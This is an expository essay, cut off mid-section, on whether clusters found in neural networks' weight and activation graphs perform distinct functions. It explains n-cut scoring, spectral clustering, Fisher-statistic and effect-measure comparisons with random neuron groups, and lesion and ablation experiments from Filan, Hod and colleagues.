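# Testing whether clusters of connected neurons in a neural network have distinct functions

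## Clusters in a network's connections and the question of their function

An artificial neural network computes with many neurons, or units, that pass numbers to one another along connections of differing strength. In a trained network, the neurons sometimes form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Researchers call these groups clusters, modules or communities. Finding clusters does not show whether they matter for what the network does. For example, if a network that recognizes handwritten digits splits into twelve clusters, it is still unknown whether each cluster does one job and whether that job differs from the others.

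A standard algorithm can find the clusters using only the network's connection strengths. Learning what the clusters do requires experiments in which a researcher runs the network on many inputs, interferes with some of its neurons and sees what changes.

### From a network to a graph

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the raw input (for a picture, one number per pixel), the last holds the outputs (say, one score for each kind of object), and the hidden layers lie between. In a dense layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Training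 adjusts the weights and biases gradually until the network gives the right answers on a large set of examples, and nobody assigns a task to any particular neuron.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for clusters by representing each network as a weighted graph. Each neuron is a node, and each connection between two neurons is an edge with the absolute value of the connection's weight. The graph therefore doesn't show whether one neuron excites or suppresses another, and it also leaves out biases.

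Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, where each channel is a node in the graph. A channel slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image to map where some pattern occurs. A two-dimensional slice of the kernel, often three weights by three, connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. The weight of the edge between them is the slice's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales a channel's activations between two layers, Filan and colleagues rescale the weights to match. Their graphs of convolutional networks include only the convolutional layers, not the input or the final dense layers.

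The weight graph can be built without running the network on any images. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) also uses a graph based on activations, in which the weight of the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations across a set of images. This graph can link neurons many layers apart, while the weight graph links only neurons in neighbouring layers.

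### Scoring a partition with the n-cut

There are a great many ways to divide a graph into groups, so a researcher needs a score that tells a clean division from a messy one. The usual score is the normalized cut, or n-cut. The degree of a neuron is the sum of the weights on its edges, and the volume of a group is the sum of its neurons' degrees. For each group, take the total weight of the edges that leave it, W, and divide by the group's volume. Then add up the results over all k groups:

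n-cut = W(group 1, rest) / vol(group 1) + … + W(group k, rest) / vol(group k)

A low n-cut means that little of the connection strength runs between groups. The n-cut divides by volume because otherwise the lowest value would often come from separating a single weakly connected neuron from all the others.

For example, suppose two neurons, a and b, feed two others, c and d, with edge weights of 0.9 for a–c and b–d and 0.1 for a–d and b–c. Every neuron then has degree 1. If a is grouped with c and b with d, each group has volume 2 and the edges between the groups have a total weight of 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. Grouping a with d and b with c raises it to 1.8. Grouping the neurons by layer, a with b and c with d, gives 2, the worst value possible with two groups, because neurons in the same layer have no edges between them.

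The score also has a reading as a probability, which Filan and colleagues give in an appendix. Pick one of the groups at random, then pick one of the edge-ends attached to it, with heavier edges more likely. The chance that this edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k. In the good division above it is one in ten. (Hod and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the sum, so their n-cut for the same partition is half as large.)

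A large graph has too many partitions to try them all, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, for which no fast exact method is known. Spectral clustering solves an easier version. It puts the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees along the diagonal of a matrix D, forms L = D − A, divides each row of L by that neuron's degree, and computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar numbers. The k numbers for each neuron serve as its coordinates, and the k-means algorithm uses them to sort the neurons into k clusters. The researcher chooses k. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12, while Hod and colleagues used 16 for smaller networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The algorithm returns k clusters from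 any graph, even one with no cluster structure, so the clusters alone are not evidence of structure, and that evidence has to come from the n-cut.

A cluster found across the whole network usually spans several layers. Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer into subclusters, reasoning that early and late layers tend to represent different things and should not be tested together. Neurons in the same subcluster never have weights between them. They are grouped together because they connect strongly to the same neurons in the layers before and after.

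### Early work: clusters without known functions

In one of the first attempts, *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) pointed out that most methods for finding communities assume that members link mainly to each other, which units within a layer do not. They instead grouped the units of a layer by how similar their connections were, so two units belong together if they tend to connect to the same units in the adjacent layers.

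Watanabe and colleagues tested their method on a problem whose answer they knew. They generated data from three small, separate networks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, and trained one larger network with 45 units per layer on all of it together. The method split the trained network back into three independent parts. When they added bundles of links among the three generating networks, the recovery stayed nearly correct with up to seven bundles and failed with eight or more.

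With real data, there was no known correct answer to check against. In a network trained on statistics of Japanese municipalities, the researchers could trace one hidden group that served only to predict certain household counts, such as single and elderly households, from a few inputs like the population aged 15 to 64. But they inferred this function from the connections rather than testing it directly. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, acknowledges that each group's function was hard to work out from the connections, and that the results changed a good deal with the threshold for counting a connection. It adds two measurements. One replaces a single input with its average value and records how much the group's activations change. The other replaces the group's activations with their averages and records how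 much each output changes.

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Daniel Filan and his co-authors used the n-cut of the weight graph to look for clusters. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on small images of digits and of clothing, then pruned them by deleting the smallest weights until only a tenth remained. With four clusters, untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. The trained and pruned ones averaged between 1.73 and 2.00, depending on the images and on whether training used dropout, which switches off neurons at random. Dividing the n-cut by four gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of it, which was roughly 60% before training and 43% to 50% after. The trained networks therefore had clusters, but Filan's team described them as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense." Some of the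 drop also comes from pruning alone, since networks that trained on random noise and learned nothing still fell to about 2.05 to 2.09 once pruned.

The 2021 paper by Filan and colleagues, which replaced the 2020 paper, extended the work to convolutional networks, including well-known ImageNet classifiers trained by others. Trained networks were often, but not always, clusterable. For instance, one family of mid-sized convolutional networks was no more clusterable after training than before unless the researchers pruned it. The 2020 paper includes a small exploratory test of function, in which the team disabled groups of neurons. In the 2021 paper, the researchers only express the hope that clusterable networks are modular in some fuller sense.

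### Three claims that are easy to run together

In his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan divides modularity into structural separation and functional specialization. It helps to split the functional half again, which leaves three claims:

1. The graph has clusters.
2. Each cluster has a function, some sub-task that a person could describe.
3. Different clusters have different functions.

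The weights are enough to establish the claim about the graph, but neither of the other claims follows from it. In one of the 2020 experiments, Filan's team trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, few enough to memorize. The networks that memorized them had an average n-cut of 1.88 after pruning, the same as networks that had learned to classify clothing, also without dropout. Random pixels contain no edges, sleeves or collars, so it is hard to see what describable sub-tasks the clusters could have been doing. An extremely low n-cut can also be an accident. Some networks in the 2021 study scored near zero because a few neurons were almost entirely disconnected from the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks rather than count them.

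A cluster can have a function without that function being distinct. Two clusters might both detect the same strokes in a picture of a digit, and a person who examined only one would find a sensible function without learning that the other shares it. Any group of neurons also does something, so evidence that a cluster does something means little without a comparison to arbitrary groups of neurons.

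Whether clusters have distinct functions matters to people who inspect AI systems. Large networks have up to trillions of weights, and one neuron may connect to more than 10,000 others, so nobody can check them neuron by neuron. Filan wants to know what a network computes in order to foresee goal misgeneralization, where a system behaves as intended in training but competently pursues something else in new situations. For example, an agent trained to reach an object that is always in the same spot may keep going to that spot after the object is moved. If clusters matched functions, an inspector could study one part at a time and combine the findings, as a programmer does with the modules of a program. If they do not match, studying the network this way would mislead the inspector. The 2020 paper warns that a method could produce false confidence in a system's safety if it gives a little insight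 but is mistaken for one that gives a lot.

### The ideal modular network and two tests

Hod and colleagues set out to test for function directly. Their target is local specialization, the degree to which parts of a network perform sub-tasks that a person can understand and that contribute to the overall task. Judging this head-on would need a person to look at each group of neurons, which is slow, so they looked for stand-ins that a computer could measure. They started from an ideal modular network that meets three conditions:

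1. Each sub-task is necessary for good performance on the whole task.
2. Only one group of neurons carries out each sub-task.
3. Each group carries out only one sub-task.

A task from the clusterability experiments shows what such a network might look like. Each picture contains two digits side by side, and the correct label is the last digit of their sum. A modular network would have one group that reads the left digit, another that reads the right digit and a third that adds them. If the group that reads the left digit is removed, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, because the network needs that digit and no other group can supply it. Hod and colleagues call a group important if removing it damages performance in this way. The argument depends on both of the first two conditions. Removing a group might not reduce accuracy if a second group did the same job, or if the group computed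 something that doesn't affect the label.

The other test comes from the requirement that each group do only one thing. Researchers often treat neurons as feature detectors that respond strongly to some pattern in the input. If a group has a single sub-task, all its neurons should respond to features relevant to that sub-task. In the example, the neurons of the left-hand reader should respond to strokes in the left half of the picture and not to strokes in the right half. Hod and colleagues call such a group coherent.

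An ideal network should pass the importance and coherence tests, but a network that passes them is not necessarily ideal. A group of neurons that read both digits would be at least as important as one that read only the left, but it would do two jobs instead of one. Two groups that duplicated each other could both be coherent. Hod and colleagues say they have no assurance that importance and coherence reliably track the kind of specialization a person would recognize, and that their methods do not identify which sub-task a group performs. They recommend using the tests to screen for groups that deserve a closer look. Both tests also compare each group with arbitrary groups of neurons, never with another cluster, so they bear more directly on whether clusters have functions than on whether those functions differ.

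## How a cluster is compared with random groups of neurons

*Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021) compares each cluster with randomly drawn groups of neurons to measure the cluster's importance or coherence. The paper is an earlier version of the one on local specialization and uses the same basic procedure. The procedure divides a network into clusters and splits each cluster by layer. It then draws random groups to match each piece, ranks the piece against them, and combines the ranks into an overall result for the network.

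### Four ways to divide one network

The team partitions every network four times, building the graph's edges from either weights or activations and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time.

For the activation graph, the researchers record each neuron's sum before the ReLU because they expect strongly negative sums to carry information about whether a feature is present, which the ReLU would erase. A convolutional channel produces a map of numbers for each image, so they reduce the map to its L1 norm. They chose Spearman's rank correlation for the edges because it picks up any steadily rising or falling relationship, including a curved one. They measure accuracy on test images that were not used to form the clusters.

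When they cluster one layer at a time, the graph contains only the links between that layer and the layers next to it. They divide the layer into as many clusters as it had when they clustered the whole network, so that the two methods are comparable.

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) calls clustering by weights "structural" and clustering by correlated activations "functional". It lists Hod's team under functional, although they used both methods. "Functional" here describes only how the graph is built. Neurons with correlated activations do not necessarily have the same function, so a cluster of them needs the same tests as any other cluster.

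The team repeated some experiments with 8 and 12 clusters instead of 16 and mostly reached the same conclusions, though a few averages fell from just above chance to below it.

### The random groups

The researchers split each cluster by layer into subclusters. For each subcluster, they draw 19 random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer as controls. They skip subclusters of a single neuron, and they skip subclusters that fill a layer because the only possible control would be the subcluster itself.

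The random groups need to be the same size as the cluster because removing more neurons tends to do more damage. If removing a cluster of 60 neurons did more damage than removing random groups of 6, the difference could be due to size alone. The random groups also need to come from the same layer as the cluster because layers differ in what their neurons represent and in how many neurons they have. Removing 20 neurons takes out nearly a third of a layer of 64 but less than a tenth of a layer of 256.

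The controls are not matched to the cluster in any other way. Spectral clustering may put unusually influential neurons together in one group and barely active ones in another, while a random group usually contains a mixture. The controls also overlap with the cluster they are meant to test, which makes a real difference harder to see. For example, a subcluster that takes up a quarter of its layer shares, on average, a quarter of its neurons with each of its random subclusters.

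### The Fisher statistic

Suppose that j of the 19 random subclusters score higher than the true one on the measure in question. The true subcluster's centred percentile is then p = (j + 0.5)/20. It is 0.025 if no random subcluster does better and 0.975 if all of them do, so low values are good. For a network with n subclusters,

Fisher statistic = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where log is the natural logarithm. A subcluster that beats all its controls adds 3.69 to the sum, and one that loses to all of them adds only 0.03.

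If the clusters were no better than random groups, each of the 20 possible percentiles would be equally likely. The statistic's chance level is therefore the average of −log p over those 20 values, which is 0.98. It would be exactly 1 if p could take any value between 0 and 1. The difference comes almost entirely from the lowest percentile, 0.025, which represents all values between 0 and 0.05. The average of −log p over that range is 4.00, but −log 0.025 is 3.69.

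Statisticians call this kind of percentile a mid-p-value because it is halfway between the probability of a result at least as extreme and the probability of a strictly more extreme one. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson, 2015) shows that if the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of −log p for a mid-p-value is at most 1.

To get a p value for the whole network, Hod's team multiplies the Fisher statistic by 2n and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. This is Fisher's standard method for combining n separate tests, but it is only approximate here. With a single subcluster, the p value can be too small: a subcluster that beats all 19 controls gets 0.025, although this happens by chance one time in 20. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues prove that the method becomes conservative once there are enough results, provided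 the results are independent and identically distributed.

The subclusters of one network are unlikely to be independent. If one subcluster has most of a layer's important neurons, fewer are left for the others. Subclusters that belong to the same cluster in neighbouring layers are strongly connected and may get similar test results. This second kind of dependence is positive, which makes a combined p value too small, so the smallest p values in the team's tables (some are below one in a billion) are less trustworthy than they look.

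### Five copies and many tests

The researchers trained five copies of each of their smaller networks, so each test gives five p values. They average the five and use the Bates distribution to calculate how often the mean of five random numbers between 0 and 1 would be that low. If all five copies have a p value of 0.2, which is weak evidence on its own, the combined value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

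The team chose the Bates method over a second round of Fisher's method because it is less sensitive to one extreme network. For example, if one copy had a p value of one in ten billion and the other four had 0.5, Fisher's method would give a combined value below one in a million, while the Bates method would give 0.225. The team used a single pretrained copy of each ImageNet network, so those networks did not need this step.

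A study that runs many tests will get some low p values by chance, so the team applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p values from its 80 combinations of network, partition and measure. The procedure ranks the p values from lowest to highest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/80. That value and all smaller ones count as significant. The procedure is meant to keep false positives to an average of at most 5% of the significant results. In the tables, 40 of the 80 p values pass, and the cutoff is 0.025.

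### The effect measure

The Fisher statistic uses only ranks, so a subcluster that narrowly beats its controls counts as much as one that does ten times better. The effect measure takes the size of the difference into account. If x is the measurement for a true subcluster and μ is the mean for its 19 random subclusters, then

effect measure = average over subclusters of 2x / (x + μ)

A subcluster contributes 1 if its measurement x equals the random mean μ and 0 if x is zero, and the maximum is 2. A value of 1.05 means x is about 10% above μ. Hod's team preferred this formula to the plain ratio x/μ because μ can be zero. If x is negative, as when accuracy rises after neurons are removed, they replace it with zero.

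Filan explains that the standard errors treat the effect measure as an estimate of its average over all the networks that training might have produced. But one copy of each ImageNet network is not enough to show how much this measure would vary between training runs.

Because the formula has a ceiling, a subcluster far above its controls raises the effect measure less than one equally far below lowers it. Suppose half the subclusters measure 0 and the other half measure 2μ. The average measurement is exactly μ, but the effect measure is 0.67. Random groups compared with other random groups would therefore also come out below 1 on average, and further below when the measurements vary a lot. The paper treats any value below 1 as worse than random, which is too strict for values slightly below 1.

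### When the two numbers disagree

In an invented example, a network has ten subclusters. Three are more important than every random subcluster and three times as important as the random mean. The other seven are half as important as the random mean, and each is less important than 14 of its 19 random controls.

| Number of subclusters | Controls that do better | p | −log p | x/μ | 2x/(x + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
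| 3 | 0 of 19 | 0.025 | 3.69 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 14 of 19 | 0.725 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The Fisher statistic is (3 × 3.69 + 7 × 0.32)/10, or about 1.33, well above the chance level of 0.98. The effect measure is (3 × 1.50 + 7 × 0.67)/10, or about 0.92, which is below 1. The Fisher statistic is high because a few clusters stand out, while the effect measure is low because most of them fall short. (The plain average of x/μ would be 1.25, so the verdict on the "average" cluster depends partly on the formula.)

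The disagreement also occurs in real networks. For example, in the team's mid-sized image classifiers, clustering the whole network by its weights gave a Fisher statistic of 1.50 for importance and an effect measure of 0.68.

Whether a Fisher statistic of 1.33 is significant depends on the number of subclusters. With ten, the chi-squared value is 26.6 on 20 degrees of freedom, and the p value is about 0.15. With 50 in the same proportions, 15 strong and 35 weak, the chi-squared value is 133.2 on 100 degrees of freedom, and the p value is about 0.015, below the team's cutoff of 0.025. The Fisher statistic and the effect measure are the same in both cases. A network with 16 clusters can have up to 64 hidden subclusters if it has four hidden layers, and up to 208 if it has 13 convolutional layers. A given Fisher statistic will therefore often look more convincing in a deeper network.

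The two numbers can also conflict in the opposite direction. If every subcluster beat 12 of its 19 controls, each would have a percentile of 0.375 and the Fisher statistic would be 0.98, no better than chance. But the effect measure would probably be above 1, because every subcluster would be better than most of its controls.

### Whether a high Fisher statistic is enough

Hod and colleagues count a significant Fisher statistic as a positive result even when the effect measure is in the opposite direction, because the partition then contains at least some specialized clusters.

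This seems reasonable for a screening tool, because someone choosing which clusters to study can accept that most will be uninteresting. In the example with 50 subclusters, 15 beat all 19 of their controls. Only two or three would do so by chance, so most of the 15 are worth studying further. The individual percentiles identify these clusters, but the Fisher statistic doesn't. Nineteen controls are too few to tell which of the 15 were lucky, and the obvious remedy is to draw several hundred more random groups for each of them.

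A high Fisher statistic for importance is much weaker support for a claim about the whole partition. Suppose someone ranked a layer's neurons by how much damage removing each one does, then cut the ranking into groups. The top groups would probably beat all their random controls, and the bottom groups would lose to all of theirs. If half the groups were at each extreme, the Fisher statistic would be 1.86, even though the procedure only sorted neurons by importance and identified no functions. If just over a quarter of the subclusters beat all their controls, the statistic exceeds chance even when every other subcluster loses to all of its controls. A high value therefore shows that the partition distributes important neurons unevenly, but it takes more evidence to show that the clusters are the network's working parts.

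The researchers have not always worded the claim the same way. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop paper from the same group, describe image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", which sounds like a statement about whole networks. Filan is more careful in his dissertation, where he says that some, but not all, of the groups that clustering finds are important and coherent. For one network he also plots how many subclusters fall at each percentile. Such a plot is more useful for judging a partition than either summary number because it shows whether most clusters do better than random groups or only a few do.

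## Importance: what removing a cluster shows

Neuroscientists learn what parts of the brain do partly by studying people with brain injuries. With an artificial network, a researcher can cause the injury on purpose, choose exactly which neurons it affects and undo it afterwards. Researchers call this a lesion or an ablation. Hod and colleagues lesion a subcluster by setting every weight into and out of its neurons to zero. They then run the damaged network on the test images, with no further training. For a subcluster c,

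importance of c = test accuracy of the intact network − test accuracy with c lesioned

If accuracy falls from 98% to 91%, the importance of c is 7 percentage points. If lesioning c makes the network less confident without changing any of its answers, the importance of c is zero.

### Results in five kinds of network

Hod's team lesioned two kinds of network trained on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with four dense hidden layers of 256 neurons, which classifies about 98% of the test images correctly. The other is a convolutional network (CNN) with three layers of 64 channels followed by a dense layer, which classifies over 99% correctly.

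They also trained 13-layer convolutional networks of a design called VGG on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the networks reached 83% to 87% accuracy. They also downloaded two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet18.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the Fisher statistic, which would be 0.98 by chance. The second is the effect measure, which is 1 when removing the average subcluster does as much damage as removing its random controls.

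| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.123 | 2.05 / 1.061 | 1.46 / 0.883 | 1.69 / 0.929 |
| CNN, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.837 | 1.10 / 0.814 | 1.73 / 1.078 | 1.46 / 0.939 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.682 | 1.15 / 0.808 | 1.40 / 0.926 | 1.56 / 0.956 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.205 | 2.15 / 1.168 | 1.89 / 1.129 | 1.66 / 1.063 |
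| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.926 | 1.29 / 0.971 | 1.30 / 0.979 | 1.31 / 0.983 |

Nineteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant, and the exception is the small CNN clustered by weights one layer at a time. But only seven of the 20 effect measures are above 1, five of them by more than two standard errors. Four of those five are for VGG-16. Hod and colleagues conclude that clustering finds an unusual number of highly important subclusters, but that the average subcluster is not always more important than a random group.

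The effect sizes vary a lot. If every subcluster in a network had the same ratio to its controls, an effect measure of 1.205 would mean that removing a subcluster lowers accuracy about 1.5 times as much as removing a random group, and 0.682 would mean that it lowers accuracy only about half as much. ResNet18's values may be no worse than chance, because they are close to 1 and the effect measure tends to fall a little below 1 even for random groups.

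The low value for the CIFAR-10 networks probably reflects many subclusters whose removal barely reduced accuracy. Small subclusters are prone to this, since removing a few channels may change the answer on only a few images, and the formula counts any gain in accuracy as zero. The effect measure for these networks also fell as the number of clusters increased, from 0.910 with 8 to 0.737 with 12 and 0.682 with 16.

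Hod's team found no clear difference between clusters based on weights and clusters based on activations, even though activations reflect how the network behaves on real images. When they clustered the whole network at once, the Fisher statistic averaged 1.78 with weights and 1.56 with activations across the five kinds of network. Activations did better only on the small CNN.

### A closer look at one network

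Averages like these hide what happens to individual clusters. An exploratory test in *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020) shows more detail, because the paper lists every subcluster of one network. This paper, the first version of the one on pruned networks, tested a pruned MLP trained with dropout to classify pictures of clothing. Dividing the network into ten clusters gave 24 subclusters in the hidden layers. The researchers lesioned subclusters rather than whole clusters, because removing a whole cluster would do a lot of damage in any case.

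They counted a subcluster as important if it met three conditions:

1. Removing it cost at least one percentage point of accuracy.
2. Removing it cost more than removing any of 100 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
3. It made up at least 5% of its layer.

Nine of the 24 subclusters met all three criteria. The largest effects were in the first hidden layer, where removing one subcluster lowered accuracy by 18.7 points and removing two others lowered it by 10.2 and 5.5 points. The subcluster with the largest effect contained about a quarter of its layer, but removing a random quarter lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. In the third layer, removing random groups raised accuracy slightly.

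Removing any of another five subclusters lowered accuracy more than removing any of the 100 random groups did, but by less than one point. For one of them, the drop was 0.16 points, or about 16 of the 10,000 test images. Because the Fisher statistic uses only ranks, it would count this subcluster as much as the one whose removal lowered accuracy by 18.7 points. Requiring a minimum drop, as the 2020 study did, avoids this problem, although the team acknowledges that its one-point cutoff is arbitrary.

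### Damage without a function

Removing a cluster could do more damage than removing a random group of neurons purely because of how the cluster's neurons are connected. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons in four clusters of 25, and each neuron in the next layer gets 70% of its input from one cluster and 10% from each of the other three. If one cluster is removed, a quarter of the neurons in the next layer lose 70% of their input and the rest lose 10%, whereas if 25 random neurons are removed, every neuron loses roughly 25%.

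The average loss is 25% either way, but an even loss mostly scales down the whole next layer together, which tends to leave the ranking of the output scores unchanged. The uneven loss changes how active neurons are relative to one another, so it is more likely to change the answer. Removing weight-based clusters could therefore have a larger effect than removing their controls, even if none of the clusters did a job that a person could describe. In that case, the lesion would mostly measure the same connections that the algorithm used to find the clusters. This is unlikely to explain all the results, because activation-based clusters also have high Fisher statistics and the algorithm that finds them doesn't use the weights.

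A part can also be essential to a behaviour without being specialized for it. Jonas and Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a processor that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation included all 3,510 transistors in the reconstructed circuit and was accurate enough to run old video games, three of which they treated as the processor's behaviours.

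When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. No transistor in the chip is specific to one game. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game stops working if it depends on an operation that the damaged chip can no longer do. Someone who got the same result from a brain might mistakenly think they had found the region responsible for that game.

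The same could be true of the subcluster whose removal caused the 18.7-point drop. It might detect something like sleeves, or it might just pass on information about part of the picture that all the later layers need. The size of the drop fits either explanation. In the later version of the 2020 paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the team says that the work provides almost no understanding of what the clusters specifically do.

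He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that understanding a system requires knowing what it does as a whole and what procedure it follows, in addition to studying its components. In their example, a cash register does addition by adding the digits from right to left and carrying, and its hardware can be mechanical or electronic. Lesions give information about the hardware. If removing a gear stops the register from working, the gear might do the carrying, or it might only turn the part that does.

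### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Lesioning a cluster means replacing its neurons' activations with some other value, and the choice of value can change the result. Hod's team effectively uses zero, since it removes the neurons' outgoing weights and they then contribute nothing to the next layer. Zero is a natural choice but not always a neutral one, because some neurons' activations may never be near zero when the network is working normally.

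A lesion can make a group of neurons look vital even if the group carries almost no information about the picture. Suppose that a group adds between 4.8 and 5.2 to the sum of a neuron in the next layer, whatever the picture shows. That neuron has a bias of −5, which roughly cancels the group's input, and its other inputs add between 0 and 3, depending on whether the picture shows a sleeve. With the group intact, the sum is roughly between 0 and 3, and the neuron detects sleeves. With the group set to zero, the sum is between −5 and −2, so the ReLU outputs zero for every picture and the network can no longer use this neuron to detect sleeves.

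Mean ablation, which Watanabe and colleagues used in 2018, replaces each activation with its average over many inputs. In this example, it would set the group's contribution to about 5, and the sleeve detector would work almost as before. The 2020 lesions fall between zero ablation and mean ablation. Filan's team describes setting the activations to zero, but the procedure in the paper sets only the incoming weights to zero. A neuron with no input still has its bias, so if the bias is positive, the neuron would still send the same number to the next layer for every picture.

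The average can be an unusual value too. If ten neurons each respond to one digit, with an activation of 10 for that digit and 0 otherwise, the average activation of each is about 1. Mean ablation would set all ten to 1 at once, which never happens on a real picture.

Resampling ablation avoids this by replacing the group's activations with those from another input chosen at random. The group is then always in a state that really occurs, but that state may conflict with the rest of the network. In the task where the network adds two digits, resampling the group that reads the left digit would give the network the left digit from another picture. The network would be right only when the two pictures had the same left digit, about 10% of the time. In other cases, a network might do worse with false information than with none.

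The best method depends on the question. Zero ablation tests whether the network can work without any signal from the group, while mean ablation is closer to testing whether the network uses how that signal varies between inputs. Hod's team also set the random control groups to zero, so some of the disturbance that zeros cause should cancel out in the comparison. But if a cluster contains unusually active neurons, setting it to zero changes the next layer's input more than setting a random group to zero. Repeating the experiment with mean or resampling ablation would show how much of the measured importance comes from this difference.

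### Functions that lesions miss

A group of neurons can also be useful but show no importance when removed, because another group does the same job or takes over. For example, the first group might keep a neuron switched off through a negative weight. Removing the group then switches the neuron on, and it may supply some of the missing information without any retraining.

Removing two groups at once can reveal this kind of compensation. Filan's team tested all 28 pairs of important subclusters from different layers of the clothing network. The table below gives the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of these pairs. Each subcluster is labelled by its layer and then its cluster, so 3-8 is the part of cluster 8 in the third layer. The drop for removing both was calculated by adding the published extra damage to the drop for removing one.

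| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2 and 3-8 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 15.8 |
| 3-2 and 4-2 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 24.2 |
| 2-2 and 4-2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1-5 and 2-2 | 10.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| 3-8 and 4-9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Removing subcluster 3-8 alone causes a drop just above the one-point cutoff, but removing it when 2-2 is already gone causes a further drop of about 12 points. This means 2-2 was at least part of what compensated for the loss of 3-8 in the intact network. In about a dozen of the 28 pairs, removing both subclusters caused a drop over a point larger than the sum of the separate drops. Measuring importance one subcluster at a time therefore underestimates how much this network uses some of its parts.

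Other pairs show the opposite pattern. Removing 3-8 and 4-9 together does about as much damage as removing either alone. This would happen if they were two links in a chain, where breaking one makes the other useless. They belong to different clusters, so if they form a chain, it crosses a cluster boundary.

The team used results like these to infer how information flows. They reasoned that if an earlier subcluster X stops being important once a later subcluster Y is removed, all of X's information must go to Y. If Y stops being important once X is removed, all of Y's information must come from X. By this reasoning, the parts of cluster 2 in different layers seem to send information to one another, as one would expect in a real module.

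But "important" is defined here much as it was for single lesions. Removing the subcluster must lower performance by more than one extra point and do more damage than removing any of the 50 random groups tried in its place. A subcluster can fail the second condition even if removing it does a lot of damage. For example, neither 2-2 nor 4-2 counts as important once the other is gone, so the rule implies that all the information from 2-2 goes to 4-2 and that 4-2 gets its information only from 2-2. Yet removing 4-2 after 2-2 lowers performance by 2.8 points, exactly as much as removing it from the intact network, when it should do no further damage if the implication were true. 4-2 stops counting as important because removing random groups from the damaged network now does as much harm. The evidence that information flows within cluster 2 is therefore weaker than it looks. The later version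 of the paper presents the reasoning as a conjecture.

Training with dropout may make compensation more common, because the network has to give good answers while random neurons are switched off. Hod's team also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight decay, and their appendix reports an effect measure for importance of 1.033 for these networks, instead of 0.682. This would suggest that dropout had been hiding the importance of many clusters. However, the same numbers appear in another table as the results of a different test, which uses images built to excite a cluster.

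At least one of the two tables must be wrong. The standard errors suggest that the problem is in the lesion table. They are between 0.003 and 0.007, which is typical of the image test on these networks, whereas the lesion results for the networks with dropout have standard errors between 0.030 and 0.066. Until someone repeats the experiment, the comparison can't settle whether dropout hides importance.

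### What a drop in accuracy can establish

If removing a cluster hurts performance far more than removing similar random groups, the network relies on those neurons as a group, at least for the images in the test. A small drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the cluster may do nothing useful or other neurons may be compensating for its loss. Removing the cluster together with others can help distinguish these possibilities, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

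Importance is even weaker evidence of whether two clusters do different things. In the two-digit task, removing the left reader, the right reader or the adder should reduce accuracy to about 10%, although the three have different functions. In another network, all three groups might take part in all three jobs and each be essential, and removing any one of them would reduce accuracy to the same level. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher would need to know what each group responds to, or which pictures the network gets wrong without it.

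## Coherence: whether a cluster's neurons respond to the same things

If removing a cluster lowers accuracy, a researcher can check which pictures the network now gets wrong. Hod and colleagues call a cluster that matters only for one class, such as trucks, coherent with respect to class labels. A cluster can also be coherent with respect to input features that occur in many classes, such as curved edges or patches of fur. The team measured both kinds of coherence and again compared each subcluster with 19 random groups of neurons. They found little sign that clusters specialize in classes, but a single image could usually excite a cluster more strongly than a random group.

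### Coherence with respect to class

The simplest measure of class coherence is the class-wise range. For each class i, let Δᵢ be the drop in accuracy on test images of that class when subcluster c is lesioned. Then

class-wise range of c = largest Δᵢ − smallest Δᵢ

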